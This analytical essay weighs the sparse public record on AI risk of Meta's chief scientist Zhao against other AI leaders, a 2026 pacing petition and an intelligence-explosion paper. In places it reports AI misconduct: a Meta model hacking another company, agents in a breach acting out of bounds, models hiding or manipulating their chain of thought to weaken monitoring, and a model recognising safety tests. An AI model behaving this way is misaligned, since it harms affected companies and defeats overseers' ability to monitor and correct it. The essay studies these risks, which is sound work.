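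The numbers in the table may also be wrong. If the winner of the race would probably lose control of what it had built, winning might be worth 1 point instead of 4. Each company would then prefer to slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and the problem would be trust more than greed. Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google who signed the petition, makes a similar argument about China in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. O'Callahan would reply that control over AI is as much in China's interest as in America's. He adds that the leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. That is true of finished models, but a company can publish one model while secretly training a better one.

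Other critics suspect that the big companies want regulation to keep out competitors. This charge fits Zhao less well than most of the prominent signatories, because Meta was trying to catch up and had the most to lose from a rule that kept every company at its current position. But a general slowdown could also have given Meta time to catch up, so self-interest can't be ruled out.

The complaint that the request is vague is harder to answer. In a clause-by-clause critique of the petition, which thezvi reproduced, Nate Soares of MIRI called "pace" a weasel word. He also doubted that "security measures" would do much against machines that improve themselves, and wanted the signatories to ask for the option to stop. In reply, thezvi argued that the petition would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop", and that governments need to prepare whether or not they ever slow anything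 down. Both points are fair, but the wording that attracted so many signatures also lets the US government satisfy the request with a small research programme. The collective-action argument explains why companies need outside help, but not how much help would be enough or when anyone should use it.

Sinofsky's phrase "their company" applies to Amodei, a chief executive, but Zhao works for Wang and Zuckerberg and can't halt Meta's research. If Zhao resigned in protest, Meta would hire someone else, possibly someone less worried, though a chief scientist's resignation would get a lot of attention. Zhao can still argue inside the company for safer research, but outsiders would see little of that.

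Events at Meta soon tested the fourth sentence of the comment. Within two weeks of the petition, news came out that one of Meta's models had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). In a 6,500-word essay, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would gain the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, and warned that delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. No comment from Zhao on the hack, the new rules or the warning has turned up.

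## How Zhao's record on risk compares with that of other AI leaders

Zhao has published less about the risks of AI than the people in comparable jobs at rival companies, and less than either of the executives above Zhao at Meta. The closest counterpart is Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also signed "Pacing the Frontier", as Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. Jared Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and is its chief AGI scientist. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the full range of mental tasks that people can.)

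| Person | Long essay or interview on risk? | Stated mechanism of harm | Probability or date | Concrete proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao (Meta) | None known; a 63-word comment | None | "Very close"; no date or probability | None of Zhao's own; signed the request for pacing tools |
| Pachocki (OpenAI) | Essay, September 2026 | Values that fail to carry over to new situations; agents with their own aims | "Next few years"; no probability | Mandatory safety bars, outside enforcement, slowdowns |
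| Kaplan (Anthropic) | Article, December 2026 | AI improving itself without human oversight | Not established | Track several measures of AI progress together |
| Legg (Google DeepMind) | Interview, 2011 | Not established | Over 50% for "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | Not established |
| Wang (Meta) | Essay, November 2026 | Loss of control over self-improving AI | Superintelligence is arriving; no probability established | Not established |
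| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Essay, August 2026 | Concentration of power | Not established | Independent directors approve safety criteria for releases |

"None" means that the person's known statements contain no answer, while "not established" leaves the question open.

### How AI could cause harm

Zhao predicted "unprecedented social and safety risks" without explaining how they would arise. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gave a technical explanation. His main worry is generalisation, meaning whether a model keeps its values in situations unlike those in its training. Similarly, a new shop assistant who has learned never to lie to customers might still read the messages on a phone a customer left behind, because nobody had covered that case.

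Developers have two main ways to train good behaviour, and Pachocki thinks both are fragile. One is to have another AI model grade each action against written principles and reward the actions that comply. This works well on average but depends on training having covered the right situations. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI's agents obeyed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that were clearly out of bounds.

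Alternatively, developers can build on the decent ideas and characters already in the pretraining data. Enough further training on very hard goals can undermine this, because the model can learn to twist good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

OpenAI's main way of catching such failures has been to read the model's chain of thought. If training never rewards or punishes the written reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki says this check is getting weaker because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Zhao worked on o1, so he could discuss this risk from experience. OpenAI hid the chain of thought in o1-preview mainly to protect it from this kind of supervision.

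Kaplan and Wang focus on AI that improves itself. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that people must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight" because alignment is still so uncertain. Wang's November essay, which Bauschard (2026) listed in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, warned that superintelligence is arriving. Zuckerberg's August essay treated the concentration of power as the greatest danger. Zhao's phrase "social and safety risks" is broad enough to cover both Wang's and Zuckerberg's worries, so it doesn't show whose view is closer to Zhao's.

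Pachocki also sets a lower threshold for danger than the one Zhao mentions. He argues that AI doesn't need to match every human ability to become very dangerous, and "just needs to surpass enough of them". Zhao's warning was about AI that exceeds the best people on almost every metric. If Pachocki is right, serious danger could arrive before Zhao's forecast comes true. Zhao did not say that the risks begin only at that point, so may well agree.

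### Dates and probabilities

Pachocki expects further jumps in ability "in the next few years" and thinks progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He gives no probability of disaster, so his long essay is only slightly more precise about that risk than Zhao's comment.

In November 2026, Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, Digg reported. He uses the term for AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can, a much lower bar than Zhao's "even the best people". People can check in January 2028 whether such a system exists, though they may argue about the definition, whereas "very close" sets no date for checking.

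Neither man's forecast gives the chance of harm, and a person who expects AGI soon may still think it will go well. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at between 5% and 50%, and added that nobody had a good estimate.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Employees of leading AI companies can publish such estimates, but few do, so it is normal that Zhao has not.

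### What to do about it

Zhao asked developers to be responsible and thoughtful. Pachocki wants "safety bars", conditions a company must meet before it develops more capable models. Companies already have voluntary versions, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Pachocki wants such bars to become widely mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them, and he hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until then.

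In November he suggested a way to set common limits, based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

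Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. He pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Such a limit would therefore miss most of what Zhao and the rest of the o1 team achieved.

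Kaplan also objects that companies could respond by changing their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

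Zuckerberg's proposal to give Meta's independent directors power over safety criteria is also concrete, but it applies only to Meta. As far as is known, Zhao hasn't publicly supported or opposed any of these ideas, apart from signing the petition's general request for pacing tools.

Detailed proposals are easier to judge than Zhao's recommendation, but publishing them doesn't make a company cautious. OpenAI published Pachocki's essay three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra. On the same day, as Constantin noted, it reported that its research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Axios also quoted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do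 the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, which are close to what Pachocki says he wants.

### Meta's part in the public warnings

In September 2026 a group of researchers published another warning, and some reports implied that Meta's leaders had helped write it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed a Bloomberg report that executives from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were urging policymakers to watch how far AI had begun to improve itself (*20余名行业领袖示警“智能爆炸”，Anthropic、OpenAI高管呼吁关注AI自我改进*, 2026).

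The warning was a paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Zhao, Wang and Zuckerberg are not among its 22 authors. Its connection to Meta is Dawn Song, a vice president at the company, whom the Korean journalist 정 (2026) listed among the authors in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*. On the paper, Song gave only the University of California, Berkeley, as an affiliation.

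*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary published by the research institute GovAI, takes the argument further than the petition does. According to the summary, only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, but companies can run many copies of an AI system in parallel. Automating the work could therefore add the equivalent of millions more researchers, who would then build better AI systems. Anthropic reported that AI was completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

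The paper calls for companies to report how much of their research they have automated and for regulators to place inspectors inside the companies, 정 wrote. It also calls for a way to cut back or pause AI development when a company fails to meet safety standards. Song told the Wall Street Journal that people now need AI to monitor the work of AI agents, because human ability alone is not enough.

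Zhao's absence from the paper isn't strong evidence of anything. Kaplan and Legg aren't on it either, and it's not known whether the organisers invited any of them.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Legg, but none of Meta's leaders did. Zhao, then at OpenAI, had no part in Meta's decisions.

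Meta also publishes safety and preparedness reports, including for Muse Spark and its Contemplating mode. These reports help readers judge Meta's models, and Meta deserves some credit for disclosing awkward results, such as Muse Spark's unusual tendency to recognise safety tests. But they are the company's statements rather than Zhao's, so they can't be used to fill in his row of the table.

### Does silence show a lack of concern?

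In June 2026, before the petition, a critic could have concluded that Zhao was probably not worried about the risks of superintelligence. Zhao leads research at a company that is trying to build it, and the critic could have assumed that anyone in that job who was worried would say so in public, which Zhao had not done.

The first premise is true. The claim that Zhao had said nothing is less certain, because the July 2025 post mentioned aligning superintelligence, and a remark about risk in Zhao's posts on X could easily have gone unnoticed. An observer could fairly have said only that no public warning from Zhao was known. Zhao may have said more since July, so the same caution applies to that period.

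The argument depends mostly on the claim that a worried person would speak up. The petition provides a rough test of that claim. On the first day, 1,134 people were concerned enough to sign, but only 70 of them (about 6%) added a comment giving their own reasons. These figures leave out people who were too cautious to sign, so they probably make worried employees look more outspoken than they are.

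Bayes' rule shows how much silence should change an observer's mind:

P(worried | silent) = P(silent | worried) × P(worried) / P(silent)

Suppose an observer starts with a 50% probability that a researcher is worried about AI risk, thinks that 94% of worried researchers would write nothing about it, and assumes that unworried researchers never write warnings. The probability that a silent researcher is worried is then 0.47 / (0.47 + 0.50), or about 48%, only slightly below the starting estimate.

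This example probably understates the evidence in Zhao's case. The 94% comes from a single occasion, but a chief scientist has many chances to speak over a year, and reporters would be glad to listen. If half of worried chief scientists would have spoken within that year, the probability that Zhao was worried falls to 33%. That is a real change, but it is far from showing that Zhao was unconcerned.

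Some insiders say senior people hide their worries. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press. He said he had heard the same people express fear, in a post that Smith (2026) reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Coxon had just quit in protest and was describing Anthropic and OpenAI, where Zhao used to work, so his remark may not hold for Meta. If it does, someone who gives only a mild public warning could still be very worried.

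Zhao's July comment showed how unreliable the critic's argument was. In June, an observer might have judged Zhao unconcerned, but by the end of July Zhao was warning of unprecedented risks. Zhao's view could have changed in between, since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach a week before the petition. But the public record in June would have looked the same if Zhao had been worried all along.

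Zhao's role is one of several ordinary explanations for his thin record. Wang and Zuckerberg speak for Meta's AI work, while Kaplan and Legg are founders and have more freedom to speak than an employee. Pachocki, like Zhao, is an employee, but he published his essay on OpenAI's website.

Zhao may also say little about risk because of temperament. Zhao has said almost nothing in public about scaling either, and after years of work on it, lack of interest is an unlikely reason. The lack of public writing about risk is therefore little evidence of what Zhao thinks about it.

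Company policy could also matter, but Meta did not stop everyone from speaking. Dozens of its employees signed the petition, and Song talked to a national newspaper about the difficulty of supervising AI agents. Meta might still restrict long essays or criticism of its own models. Song also has a university post, which makes it easier to publish independently, and Zhao is not known to have one.
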